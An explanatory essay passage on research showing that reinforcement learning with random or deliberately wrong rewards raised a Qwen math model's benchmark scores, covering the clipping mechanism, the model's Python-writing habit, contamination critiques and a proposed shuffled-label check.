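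### Better mathematics from random rewards

A model can improve even when its rewards carry no information about what it did. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Normally, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, initially solved 49.4 per cent of a standard set of 500 problems. Rewarding right answers raised this by 29.1 percentage points. Rewards decided by a simulated coin flip raised it by 21.4 points, and rewards for particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

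The main explanation for the coin-flip result is a limit in the training algorithm. The model writes several answers to a question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. With random rewards, these comparisons cancel out over time. But the algorithm also limits how far one update can raise a word's probability, say to 20 per cent above its starting value. A word that starts at 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024. Beyond that point, above-average rewards no longer raise its probability, but below-average rewards still lower it. A word that starts at 0.9 can never reach its limit, which would be 1.08. A similar limit on decreases treats rare and common words alike. Random rewards therefore favour whatever the model was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, the improvement was no longer reliable.

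Random rewards happened to help Qwen2.5-Math-7B because they strengthened a habit it already had. It wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were right more often than the others. Random rewards raised the share to as much as 95.6 per cent. Making every answer begin "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's accuracy to 64.4 per cent without any training. The same sentence cut a general-purpose Qwen model's accuracy from 41.6 to 22.2 per cent, so strengthening a habit isn't always useful. Models from the Llama and OLMo families, which lacked an effective habit of this kind, mostly gained nothing from random or incorrect rewards.

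Other researchers suspect that Qwen had already seen some of the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that this contamination makes the results unreliable, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes layers through which training seems to bring out memorised answers. The second paper counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, though a switch to Python could also explain some of these cases. Shao and colleagues' own results give the suspicion some support. On questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, random and incorrect rewards each added about 10 points. On the 2025 competition, held after the models' training data ended, every substitute for correct rewards added less than 5 points.

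*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data it describes as free of this problem. It found that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are, and warns against treating this change as a substitute for a real signal. In a revised summary from February 2026, Shao and colleagues also say that large gains from random rewards need not reflect real improvement in ability.

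A coin flip favours right and wrong answers equally, so it has no sign for the model to discover. Shao and colleagues' reward for wrong answers is closer to a reversed sign, but it is not a true reversal. They chose questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded only that answer, so every other wrong answer earned 0, just like the right one. They suggest that many of the rewarded answers were nearly correct, so much of the reasoning behind them was worth strengthening. A true reversal, which *Reasoning or Memorization?* includes among its rewards, gives 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every right one, so a model that fully learned from it would get everything wrong.

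These results make it harder to tell whether a model has learned from its users. If its test scores rise after training on their reactions, the training may only have strengthened a useful habit. Developers could check by repeating the training with the positive and negative labels shuffled. If the scores rose just as much, the users' approval would not explain the improvement.
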